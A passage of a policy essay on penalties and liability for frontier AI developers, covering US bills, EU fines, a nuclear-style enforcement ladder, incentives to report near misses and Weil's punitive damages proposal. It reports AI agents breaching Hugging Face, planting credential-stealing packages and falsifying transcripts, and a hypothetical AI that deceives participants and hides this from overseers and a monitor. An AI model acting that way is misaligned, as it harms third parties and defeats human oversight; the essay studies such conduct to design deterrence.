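The July breaches also changed the debate in the United States. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill Baeza Garcia reported on, would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, lists penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

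The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, has a similar structure. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, rising to $10 million under the section on emergency orders. Wilful violations would be crimes. The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would cover an agent's escape more easily than California's law does.

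The emergency orders could suspend or restrict a model even when the developer used it only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the July bill. This would close the gap the companies may be able to use in Europe. But the bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models.

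By December there were three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act (revised)** | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
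| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the outline as combining civil penalties with "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's models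 did against Hugging Face.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but they worry that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but developers would not face most of its rules until September 2028.

The emergency orders are the most valuable part of these bills against irreversible harm, because the government could use them before a disaster. They also need a penalty that makes companies obey.

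### Are daily penalties large enough?

A daily penalty works best against a continuing violation. Each day the developer must either comply or pay again, so the total rises until it complies. The legislature also does not have to guess how long a company will resist.

A developer making $30 million a day from a model that the government has ordered it to shut down could pay the Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day and keep the other $10 million. Over a year, the penalties would total $7.3 billion. Under the July FRONTIER Act, at $10 million a day, they would total $3.65 billion, assuming a single violation. Tully reported that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, which could cover the higher rate for more than 16 years.

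No company would openly defy the US government for 16 years. A court could hold its officers in contempt, and prosecutors could use the July bill's criminal provisions long before the money ran out. These personal consequences would probably do more than the daily fines to make a rich developer comply.

For a harm that is over quickly, a daily penalty barely accumulates. A developer might publish the weights of a dangerous model and take them down the next morning, after thousands of people have copied them. If the law counts that as one violation lasting one day, the July FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum is $1 million. A court could instead treat every day that copies remain online as a new violation, which would increase the total. But the developer can't recall the copies, so it couldn't stop the additional fines by complying, and they would be useful only as a deterrent before the release.

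A minimum penalty can help when a regulator or court is inclined to be lenient. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have set a minimum of $1 million a day. The newer House bills set maximums instead, which protect companies from excessive fines but don't guarantee that a serious first offence will be expensive.

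### What could the largest European fine deter?

The EU's maximum is by far the largest monetary penalty in the laws now in force. Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. A fine of 3 percent of that revenue would be about $12.1 billion. This is a large sum, but it is roughly a month of Alphabet's profits, so the company could easily pay it.

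The same fine is only 1.2 percent of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the Commission can impose the fine without waiting for a disaster.

Take a breach that carries the risk from Shavell's problem above, a 1 percent chance of the $1 trillion disaster, or $10 billion of expected harm. The expected fine depends mainly on when the Commission finds out:

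| When the Commission finds the breach | Chance of a fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Always, before any disaster** | 100% | $12.1 billion |
| **One time in five, before any disaster** | 20% | $2.4 billion |
| **Only if the disaster happens** | 1% | $121 million |

If every breach were detected, the $12.1 billion fine would exceed the expected harm even for a trillion-dollar risk. The Commission would have to catch about 83 percent of such breaches for the expected fine to equal the expected harm of $10 billion. If it caught one in five, a developer would still have reason to commit a breach worth $3 billion to it. If breaches were discovered only after a disaster, a gain of $150 million would be reason enough to commit one.

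These figures assume the maximum fine every time. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first breach that did little damage. If it fined Alphabet a tenth of the maximum, every figure in the last column would also be a tenth as large.

For developers with less than €500 million in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million, because 3 percent of their turnover would be less than that. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would face the same maximum, even if it was about to release one of the most dangerous models in the world. Turnover is also taken from the previous financial year, so if a company's revenue is doubling every few months, the maximum lags behind its current revenue.

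Losing access to the European market could cost a developer more than a fine. If a model earned its developer €10 billion a year in Europe, a six-month restriction would cost €5 billion in revenue, and the Commission could impose a fine as well. That threat should make a large developer answer the Commission's letters, allow evaluations and fix a known weakness when asked. The threat gives much less protection against a developer that thinks its next model will win the race, or against a start-up with no European customers to lose. Restricting sales in Europe also wouldn't contain a model that had already escaped from a laboratory in California.

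## Can penalties be graduated by danger before any harm occurs?

The European Commission can fine a developer for breaching a safety duty before anyone suffers harm, but the AI Act leaves it to decide how its response should increase with the danger. One option is to keep graduated sanctions but base each step on dangerous conduct instead of accumulated damage.

Preventing a one-off disaster takes routine work. A frontier developer has to test every model, guard the weights, report incidents and follow its own safety plan. It can fail at any of these duties without causing a disaster, and it has to keep performing them. The duties therefore provide the repeated dealings that the disaster itself lacks.

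Safeguard failures also provide far more evidence than disasters do. Suppose a disaster happens only if four independent safeguards fail in the same year, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance of a disaster is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but there is a 34 percent chance that at least one safeguard fails. If the developer neglects its safety work and each safeguard's chance of failing rises to 30 percent, a disaster becomes 81 times as likely, at 0.81 percent a year. A regulator would probably still see no disasters for decades, but it would see the average number of failed safeguards rise from 0.4 to 1.2 a year. Counting failures works less well if a single cause can defeat all four safeguards, as a model that deceives its developer might.

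### Liability or regulation?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared making people pay for accidents afterwards with regulating their conduct beforehand. The choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more than regulators about their own models, which favours liability. A regulator that misjudges a practice may ban something harmless or permit something deadly, while a company that expects to pay for harm can act on what it knows. But no developer has a record to learn from when a disaster has never happened, and a government may know more than a developer about who is trying to steal the developer's models. In his later work, Shavell gives the example of an insecticide that the state knows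 to be carcinogenic but its user does not, so the threat of damages won't make the user careful about that danger.

One argument for regulation is that even a trillion-dollar company could not pay for the worst harms. Another is that a developer might escape a lawsuit. Victims of an epidemic might never learn that a model had helped a terrorist start it, and if they did, the developer could argue that the terrorist would have succeeded without the model.

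Cost normally favours liability, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas a regulator has to check everyone. Shavell guesses that penalising all the dangerous behaviour that could lead to ordinary accidents would produce at least a thousand times as many cases. That would be impractical for icy pavements and bad driving, but there are few frontier developers to inspect. If inspecting ten of them cost $20 million each per year, the programme would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points.

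The case for regulating catastrophic AI risks is strong, but liability is still useful. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers can escape paying. A developer that meets every rule may still know of a danger the rules miss, and liability gives it a reason to address that danger.

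### Fining the act

Act-based sanctions also deter parties with much less money than harm-based sanctions require. Suppose the act in Shavell's earlier example, which has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm, is worth $50 to someone. If the law penalises only harm, the threat deters him only if he has at least $500, since 10 percent of $500 is $50. If the law penalises the act itself every time, assets of $50 are enough.

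The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a $2 billion safety programme that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. Damages would persuade the owners to pay for it only if they had at least $500 billion to lose, because 0.4 percent of $500 billion is $2 billion. A fine for not having the programme could persuade a developer worth little more than $2 billion, provided the regulator caught every violation. If the regulator caught one violation in five, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, and the developer would need enough assets to pay it.

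Garoupa and Obidzinski point out that act-based sanctions have the disadvantage of punishing more people. Most of those people will have caused no harm. The authority also has to know which acts are dangerous. Shavell suggests that safety regulators therefore choose rules they can judge with confidence and check easily. Regulators require hotels to install sprinklers, for example, but do not limit how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. Similarly, an AI regulator could more easily check whether a test environment has a route to the internet than judge whether a model is safe.

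### The nuclear ladder

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a graduated scale based on danger since April 2000. Its Reactor Oversight Process rates each reactor every quarter, using inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen performance indicators that the plant's owner submits. The older scheme rated reactors only about once every two years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, a poor score under that scheme could put a plant on a watch list but led to little beyond observation.

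Even if nobody was hurt, the NRC gives each finding a colour according to its significance for safety: green for very low, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. The colours determine the reactor's place in the Action Matrix, a five-column table that the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* sets out. The version below dates from 2023, before the NRC relaxed some of the rules.

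| Column | What puts a reactor there | Response | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Only green results | Ordinary inspections; the operator corrects its own problems | Not needed |
| **2** | One or two white results in the same broad area | The operator finds the cause, and inspectors check its work | Inspectors are satisfied |
| **3** | One yellow, or three whites at once in the same area | A wider inspection, which also asks whether the plant's safety culture contributed | Inspectors are satisfied |
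| **4** | One red, several yellows, or a serious decline that spreads or persists | A much deeper inspection, an outside review of safety culture and a meeting with the commissioners; the NRC may order a shutdown | The operator meets every condition in a published letter |
| **5** | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can protect the public | A shutdown order | The commissioners discuss with managers what must change before a restart |

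A single red finding sends a reactor from Column 1 straight to Column 4, so the NRC can respond severely to a first failure. The NRC normally places a plant in Column 4 before Column 5, but it doesn't have to. Moving back to a lower column is deliberately slower. A plant in Column 4 stays there until it has met all its commitments, even if inspectors have closed every original finding, and the NRC can continue extra inspections for up to two years afterwards.

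The NRC responds mainly by taking up more of the operator's time and restricting its freedom, rather than by imposing fines. Similarly, in Harrington's model, much of the deterrence came from the prospect of closer inspection. Officials can also depart from the table. In February 2015 the NRC moved the Monticello plant to Column 2 when the rules would have put it in Column 4. The agency's most senior staff official must approve such departures and inform the commissioners.

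### Has it worked?

*Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear, averaged the ratings of 106 reactors from late 2000 to the end of 2023. The overall average was 1.22, so reactors spent at least about 78 percent of the time in Column 1. The worst, Fort Calhoun, averaged 2.28. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (March 2026), by one of the NRC's commissioners, reports that unplanned shutdowns and workers' total radiation dose have fallen since the process began.

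These trends don't show that the ladder caused the improvement. Operators gained experience over the same years, and the industry has its own safety body, which inspects plants and compares them. No similar group of American reactors went without the ladder.

The ladder also seems better at finding weak plants than at improving them. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) calculated that nearly 20 percent of operating reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the previous decade in what it called the penalty box. Nor did the ladder prevent every near miss. In 2002, two years after the ladder was introduced, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Crowell cites the case as evidence that individual operators can go badly wrong even in a mature industry.

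In 2026 the NRC made its graduated oversight of reactors less strict. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, lists the main changes in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). White findings that operators identify themselves no longer count towards a plant's column, and several white results together no longer put a plant in Column 3. The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a problem. Together with earlier reductions, its decisions cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The NRC justifies this cut in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* by citing 25 years of improving performance.

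That is a reasonable argument for inspecting less where inspectors rarely find anything, but good results may partly depend on the inspections. Crowell describes a dissenting staff view that recording fewer small problems while abolishing a team inspection would be a major departure from graduated oversight. The commissioners kept that inspection but made it smaller and less frequent. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees asked the NRC what would make it restore a requirement it had dropped. It's a good question to settle before loosening any graduated system.

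### What an AI regulator would lack

The colour given to a weak safeguard on an AI model would depend much more on judgement than the colour given to a reactor fault. Engineers can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the risk of core damage, but nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for the safeguard. Power Magazine puts the American reactor fleet's operating experience at more than 4,000 reactor-years. Ten frontier developers would need 400 years to accumulate 4,000 developer-years, and their products change far more from year to year than a reactor does.

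The NRC also permanently stations at least two inspectors at every plant, while the Commission has 36 people to evaluate the whole industry's models. And unlike a reactor, a model that has been copied can still spread after a shutdown order.

An AI regulator could still rate failures roughly by asking what would have happened if the next safeguard had failed too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers four tests of irreversibility, applied in turn: whether people could contain the problem, regain control of the system, restore the technology and restore society. An agent that deletes a backed-up database might pass all four. Stolen weights fail the first, because nobody can contain the copies. These tests are much cruder than a calculated probability, but they are enough to rate an escaped model as more dangerous than a late report.

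### A ladder for a frontier developer

An AI version of the nuclear ladder might look like this. The deadlines are illustrative, and the upper steps would require a power to stop developers that California and New York haven't given their regulators.

| Step | Trigger | Response | Deadline | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Notice** | A late report or another lapse that adds little danger | The regulator tells the developer to correct it | 14 days | The regulator confirms the correction |
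| **2. Inspection** | One safeguard fails but several others still work, or the developer misses a Step 1 deadline | A fine large enough to outweigh the saving; inspectors look for the cause | 30 days to explain the failure | Inspectors confirm that the developer has removed the cause |
| **3. Restriction** | Only one working safeguard remains between a model and severe harm | The developer pays a larger fine and pauses the release or the type of test that failed | 7 days to submit a repair plan | Outside experts fail to break the repaired safeguards; extra inspections continue for six months |
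| **4. Suspension** | A model escapes its developer's control, or an intruder gains access to its weights | The developer stops running the model, secures every copy it can and preserves the records | 24 hours | The model passes the regulator's own tests; extra inspections continue for two years |
| **5. Exclusion** | The regulator no longer trusts the developer with dangerous models | The developer loses permission to train or run them | The date in the order | A new application, with no automatic return |

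The rules for skipping steps matter as much as the steps:

- The danger determines where a developer starts, so a first violation can lead directly to Step 4 or 5.
- A bad record can move a developer up, but a good one can't move it below the step that matches the danger.
- Hiding a failure or lying about it adds at least one step.
- If severe harm could occur before a deadline expires, the regulator moves up at once.
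- An official who wants to use a lower step has to sign and publish the reasons.

If the company that saves $2 million by skipping a security review has only one safeguard left, it is at Step 3, and the regulator delays the release of its next model by 30 days. If the model would earn $10 million a day, the delay would cost $300 million. Even a 1 percent chance of that delay has an expected cost of $3 million, which is more than the company saved. The delay would probably hurt a rich developer more than the $1 million fine it could face in California. A start-up with no revenue would lose less income, but it might fall behind its competitors.

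OpenAI's July breach would have started at Step 4. About 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, and some falsified the transcripts of their activity. But the ladder would have been more useful in May, when OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A regulator that knew could have restricted similar work two months before the agents reached Hugging Face. That might not have prevented the July breach, because the two incidents may have had different causes. However, OpenAI did not report the May incident to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator had no chance to impose restrictions.

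### Would developers hide their near misses?

Penalties graduated by danger give developers a reason not to report incidents that caused no harm. If an agent escapes for an hour and does no damage, the developer may be the only one who knows, and reporting the escape could lead to months of delay. The developer may even stop looking for such events. The regulator would then lose the early warnings that the scheme depends on.

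In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for a violation is $50 million and the regulator catches one in five violators. A violator that keeps quiet expects to pay $10 million. If the regulator charges $9.9 million to anyone who confesses, violators do slightly better by confessing, but they still pay almost as much, so they have almost no extra reason to commit the violation. The regulator also saves money because it needs to investigate only those who have not confessed. When the harm is irreversible, reporting has a larger benefit, since a report may arrive in time to prevent the harm.

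The discount for self-reporting has to be much deeper for near misses, because they leave no victims to complain. If the fine is $50 million and the chance of discovery is only 2 percent, the expected fine for keeping quiet is $1 million, and confessing has to cost less than that. Bad publicity alone might cost more. If it costs $10 million, the developer will keep quiet even if the regulator waives the entire fine.

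A larger penalty or a higher chance of discovery would change this result. With a 2 percent chance of discovery, the penalty for a concealed near miss would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh the $10 million. If rewards and protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 20 percent, a penalty over $50 million would be enough. Protecting employees who report is therefore probably more practical than relying on enormous fines.

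Forgiveness also needs limits. If a report cancelled every consequence, a developer could skip the $2 million review, confess and keep the money. A sensible rule would waive the fine for an honest failure but take back whatever the developer had saved. It should not waive a restriction that the danger requires. A company that reports an open route to its weights deserves credit, but it still has to close it. Similarly, the NRC no longer moves a plant into a worse column for a white finding that the plant identified itself, but inspectors still follow up.

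Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the aviation regulator may still record the violation if it learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on record. International rules also require investigations of serious near misses to look for causes rather than blame, a principle that Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI.

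NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots would transfer only partly to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but few frontier developers, so removing a developer's name from a report about an escaped model would do little to hide its identity. Individual engineers could still report confidentially to an independent body, as pilots do to NASA, and that body could warn other developers with the same weakness.

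### What developers have to report now

Current AI rules provide neither strong duties nor strong protection. Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework requires developers to report near misses. They also note that the developer can see that a model has given dangerous help but may never learn what the user did with it, while the people who see the harm may not know that a model was involved.

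Gomez and colleagues devised eight criteria for deciding when to pass incidents to higher authorities and tested them on ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international response. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers entered an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had followed, so a rule based on damage could easily have missed it.

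The exercise identified four reasons why current rules miss incidents:

- They often require confirmed harm, even when the danger is plain earlier.
- They judge each incident alone, so many small harms with one cause never reach the threshold.
- They use legal tests that a developer can't check against its own data, such as a breach of fundamental rights.
- They look for separate events and so miss continuing problems, such as psychological harm among a chatbot's users.

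For continuing problems, Gomez and colleagues would watch for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud. These diagnoses are useful, but the evidence for them is thin. The researchers chose the ten cases and applied their own criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions. Their criteria also excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because AI was not a cause of the attack.

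What the EU's rules cover depends on how broadly officials read them. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. The Institute for Law & AI argues that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, which could include the attack, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The institute suggests also promising that the AI Office will monitor rather than punish developers that report all their incidents. That promise should exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, or developers could escape punishment for it by filing reports.

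In California, a developer that must report an incident need only give its date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. The law doesn't let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation. An executive order now requires officials to recommend a wider definition of an incident that would cover a loss of control like the July breach. The institute would make developers report an escape, a theft of weights or an autonomous cyberattack as soon as it happens, even if it causes no harm. It would also require them to report near misses and have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting by failing to check. These triggers suit a ladder of penalties well because they depend on events that an engineer can observe, unlike California's current test for deception.

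### Penalties on individuals

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while the manager who skipped the test may already have collected a bonus and left. Penalties on individuals can correct this. They also matter when the company can't pay, which is why Shavell expects criminal sanctions to support safety rules where monetary penalties are not enough. In his analysis, fines should be used before prison because prison costs society far more.

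Recovering pay is the mildest option. American stock exchanges require a listed company that has to correct its accounts to take back executives' excess bonuses from the previous three years, even if the executives did nothing wrong. Anthropic's listing brings it under this rule, but the rule covers accounting errors, not safety. A legislature could extend it to safety breaches. Suppose a manager earns an extra $3 million by releasing a model before its tests are complete. If a $20 million bonus remains recoverable for five years, and the breach has a 40 percent chance of being discovered in that time, the manager's expected loss is $8 million, more than the gain. The threat of losing a bonus would do less to deter a founder who owns billions of dollars in shares.

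Disqualification can also apply to founders. British courts can ban an unfit company director from running companies for two to 15 years. An AI regulator could bar someone from senior posts at frontier developers, which would also keep a person who has repeatedly ignored serious warnings from doing so again in such a post. The ban would be less useful if that person could move to a country that didn't recognise it.

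Criminal liability is the most severe sanction and the hardest to apply. Since 2016, British law has allowed up to seven years in prison for a senior banker whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the banker knew of the risk, and they can bring the charge only after the bank has failed. An AI offence aimed at irreversible harm should therefore cover reckless conduct before a disaster, such as knowingly defying an order to secure a model's weights.

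Existing hacking law is an uncertain alternative. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could plausibly apply to AI agents that break into other companies' systems, but courts would have to decide whose intent counts. The institute recommends that Congress extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such intrusions.

Personal penalties can also encourage concealment, because an engineer who might go to prison for an honest mistake has a strong reason to delete the log. The law should therefore reserve the harshest penalties for lying, destroying records and knowingly ignoring a serious danger, and it should protect people who promptly report ordinary errors. It should also make a senior executive responsible for each main safety duty. Otherwise the company may blame a junior employee who had no power to delay the release.

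### Meeting the metric and missing the risk

If regulators use a score to decide who faces a restriction, companies will try to game it. A developer might train its model to pass the regulator's standard tests, divide one serious failure into several minor ones, or spend its security budget on whatever inspectors check. It can do this without breaking any rule. California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But as the Institute for Law & AI notes, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

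A regulator can also make its own measure unreliable. Now that the NRC records fewer minor problems, its count of findings will fall even if the plants are no safer. Crowell asked staff to check whether operators deal properly with the problems that inspectors no longer record, and to decide in advance which signs would show that the changes had done harm.

An AI regulator could make its measures harder to game by changing its tests without notice and inspecting some systems at random. It could also look closely at developers with suspiciously clean records. If similar developers report an average of six near misses a quarter, a developer with the same underlying rate would report none in only about one of every 400 quarters. A developer that reports none may have become unusually safe, or it may have stopped looking for near misses. An inspection would help show which, and it should not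 count as a penalty unless inspectors find that the developer has hidden something.

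## Can courts charge developers for disasters that could never be compensated?

A regulator can penalise a developer for a near miss only if a legislature has given it that power, whereas people injured by an AI system can already sue. But ordinary damages cover only the injury that occurred, and they may be impossible to collect after the worst disasters. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge developers for those disasters before they happen. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

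### Punitive damages as a multiplier

Economists usually justify punitive damages by pointing to the harms that never reach a court. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose an act does harm *H* and the injurer has to pay for it with probability *q*. Damages of *D* then cost the injurer *qD* on average. For that to equal the harm, the court has to set

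*D* = *H*/*q*.

*Deterrence and Damages* gives the example of a violation with a 25 percent chance of punishment, for which the penalty should be four times the harm. At those odds, a company that secretly dumps waste and does $10 million of harm each time should owe $40 million whenever it loses in court, including $30 million in punitive damages. On average, it pays once every four incidents, and that payment equals the total harm from all four.

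On this view, it doesn't matter how badly the company behaved. Calandrillo (2012) concludes that courts should award punitive damages even without egregious conduct if the defendant has escaped liability before, and that huge awards for merely offensive behaviour can deter too much. But American courts still require malice or recklessness, perhaps because many judges see punitive damages as expressing society's disapproval.

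The multiplier doesn't help with an uninsurable risk, meaning a risk of harm so large that no court could enforce an award for it and no insurer could cover it. The multiplier makes a company pay for harm it caused but wasn't held liable for, while Weil's damages would make a company pay for harm it risked but, by luck, didn't cause. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls Weil's proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages.

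### How the proposal works

Weil would first make developers strictly liable. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, there may be no such precaution. Courts also rarely ask whether the defendant should have undertaken the activity. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. The law imposes strict liability on some activities because they are dangerous even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and would add frontier AI development.

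Weil illustrates the punitive damages with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive an equal share of that $2 billion, or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

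*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, in which Weil sets out the calculation, gives this formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

- *N* is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected from the deployment: its probability multiplied by its size.
- *CP*/*CT* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages divided by all the compensable harm to be expected from the deployment.
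- *EP*/*EA* measures how closely this plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, compared with the average injury the system causes.

### How large would the awards be?

Suppose a deployment carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected loss is $100 million. The developer should expect to pay that amount, but it will pay only if a near miss injures someone who then sues. If the chance of this is 10 percent, the award has to be $1 billion, because 10 percent of $1 billion is $100 million. The less likely a near miss is, the larger the award has to be:

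| Chance of a compensable near miss | Award needed | Expected payment by a developer worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | $100 million | $100 million |
| **10%** | $1 billion | $100 million |
| **1%** | $10 billion | $100 million |
| **0.1%** | $100 billion | $10 million |
| **0.01%** | $1 trillion | $1 million |

At 0.1 percent, the judgment-proof problem returns. The developer in the table can pay only a tenth of the award, and even Anthropic would have had to spend most of the cash it held before its stock-market listing. In the last row, a near miss is no more likely than the disaster, and the award is as large as the harm that the developer couldn't have paid for.

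Weil's clinical trial example leaves out this adjustment. The awards total $2 billion, which is correct only if the deployment was certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If the chance was 10 percent, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct for this, each participant should have received $200 million. The formula includes this correction if *CT* is the harm expected at the time of deployment. But Weil also suggests that courts could measure the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction and make the awards too small.

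The court also has to decide which harms count as uninsurable. Weil set the line at $1 trillion in the original paper but in the interview suggested starting near $10 billion, roughly the largest insurance policy then available. A developer that could insure itself for $100 billion would owe ordinary damages for harms up to that amount and punitive damages only for the risk of larger ones.

American law also undervalues the loss of life. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of the argument would reach that result, but still wants legislatures to change the rule.

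### Disasters that give no warning

Weil accepts that the proposal works poorly if near misses are unlikely, because a developer that expects none has no reason to expect extra liability, however dangerous its system is.

There are some reasons to expect near misses. A misaligned system may have narrow goals or a short time horizon, or may not realise that people will catch it. It may also try to gain power and fail. Even a system that could wait might act early, because its developer could retrain it before a better opportunity comes. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, because the agents had a narrow goal and people discovered what they had done.

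The rule could work even if few such cases reached court. If a legislature announced it in advance, developers would take precautions because they expected to pay damages, and in the best case no court would ever award them. But each developer has to believe that its own system would probably cause a visible, limited harm before it caused a catastrophe. That is plausible for a clumsy agent, or for a model that helps incompetent criminals before it helps a competent one. It is least plausible for the kind of system mentioned earlier, which behaves well until it can take control. Weil sees no strong reason to think disasters without warning are likely, but that lack of evidence is not very reassuring when the harm would be permanent.

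A near miss also has to injure someone before a court can charge the developer for it. If an escaped agent does no damage, nobody has a claim, and only a regulator could penalise the escape.

### Suppressing the warning instead of the danger

A developer might prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a disaster. In the example above, suppose a $5 million filter cuts the chance of a near miss from 10 to 1 percent but doesn't make a disaster any less likely. If courts still awarded $1 billion per near miss, the developer's expected payment would fall from $100 million to $10 million, a gain of $85 million after the cost of the filter.

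Weil's formula is meant to prevent this. The filter reduces the expected compensable harm, *CT*, so each remaining victim receives a larger share of *N*. The award for a near miss rises to $10 billion, so the expected payment stays at $100 million and the filter no longer saves the developer any punitive damages. This works only if the court notices that near misses have become rarer and the developer can pay the larger award, and it fails if the developer eliminates near misses completely, because the developer then pays nothing.

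Weil's other answer is to make the award depend on how closely the injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. Weil calls this link an elasticity. It is 1 if the precautions that would halve a plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent. Suppose half of a system's expected harm comes from deceiving people, with an elasticity of 1, and half from careless mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. If *N* is $100 million, the formula assigns about $83 million to the victims of deception and $17 million to the victims of mistakes, which gives the developer more reason to prevent deception.

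To calculate these weights, a court would have to know how a precaution the developer didn't take would have affected the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. Exact figures are unrealistic, but a court could probably tell that an agent deceiving its overseers is a more worrying sign than an agent miscalculating an invoice.

Liability, like penalties for near misses, can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The damages Weil proposes could make this worse. If a developer's own tests put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the plaintiffs' experts will use that figure, and the award will rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. Weil would also hold developers responsible for what they should have known, but it is hard to prove what a test would have found if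 nobody ran it. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better alongside a legal duty to test models and keep the results.

### What the Constitution allows

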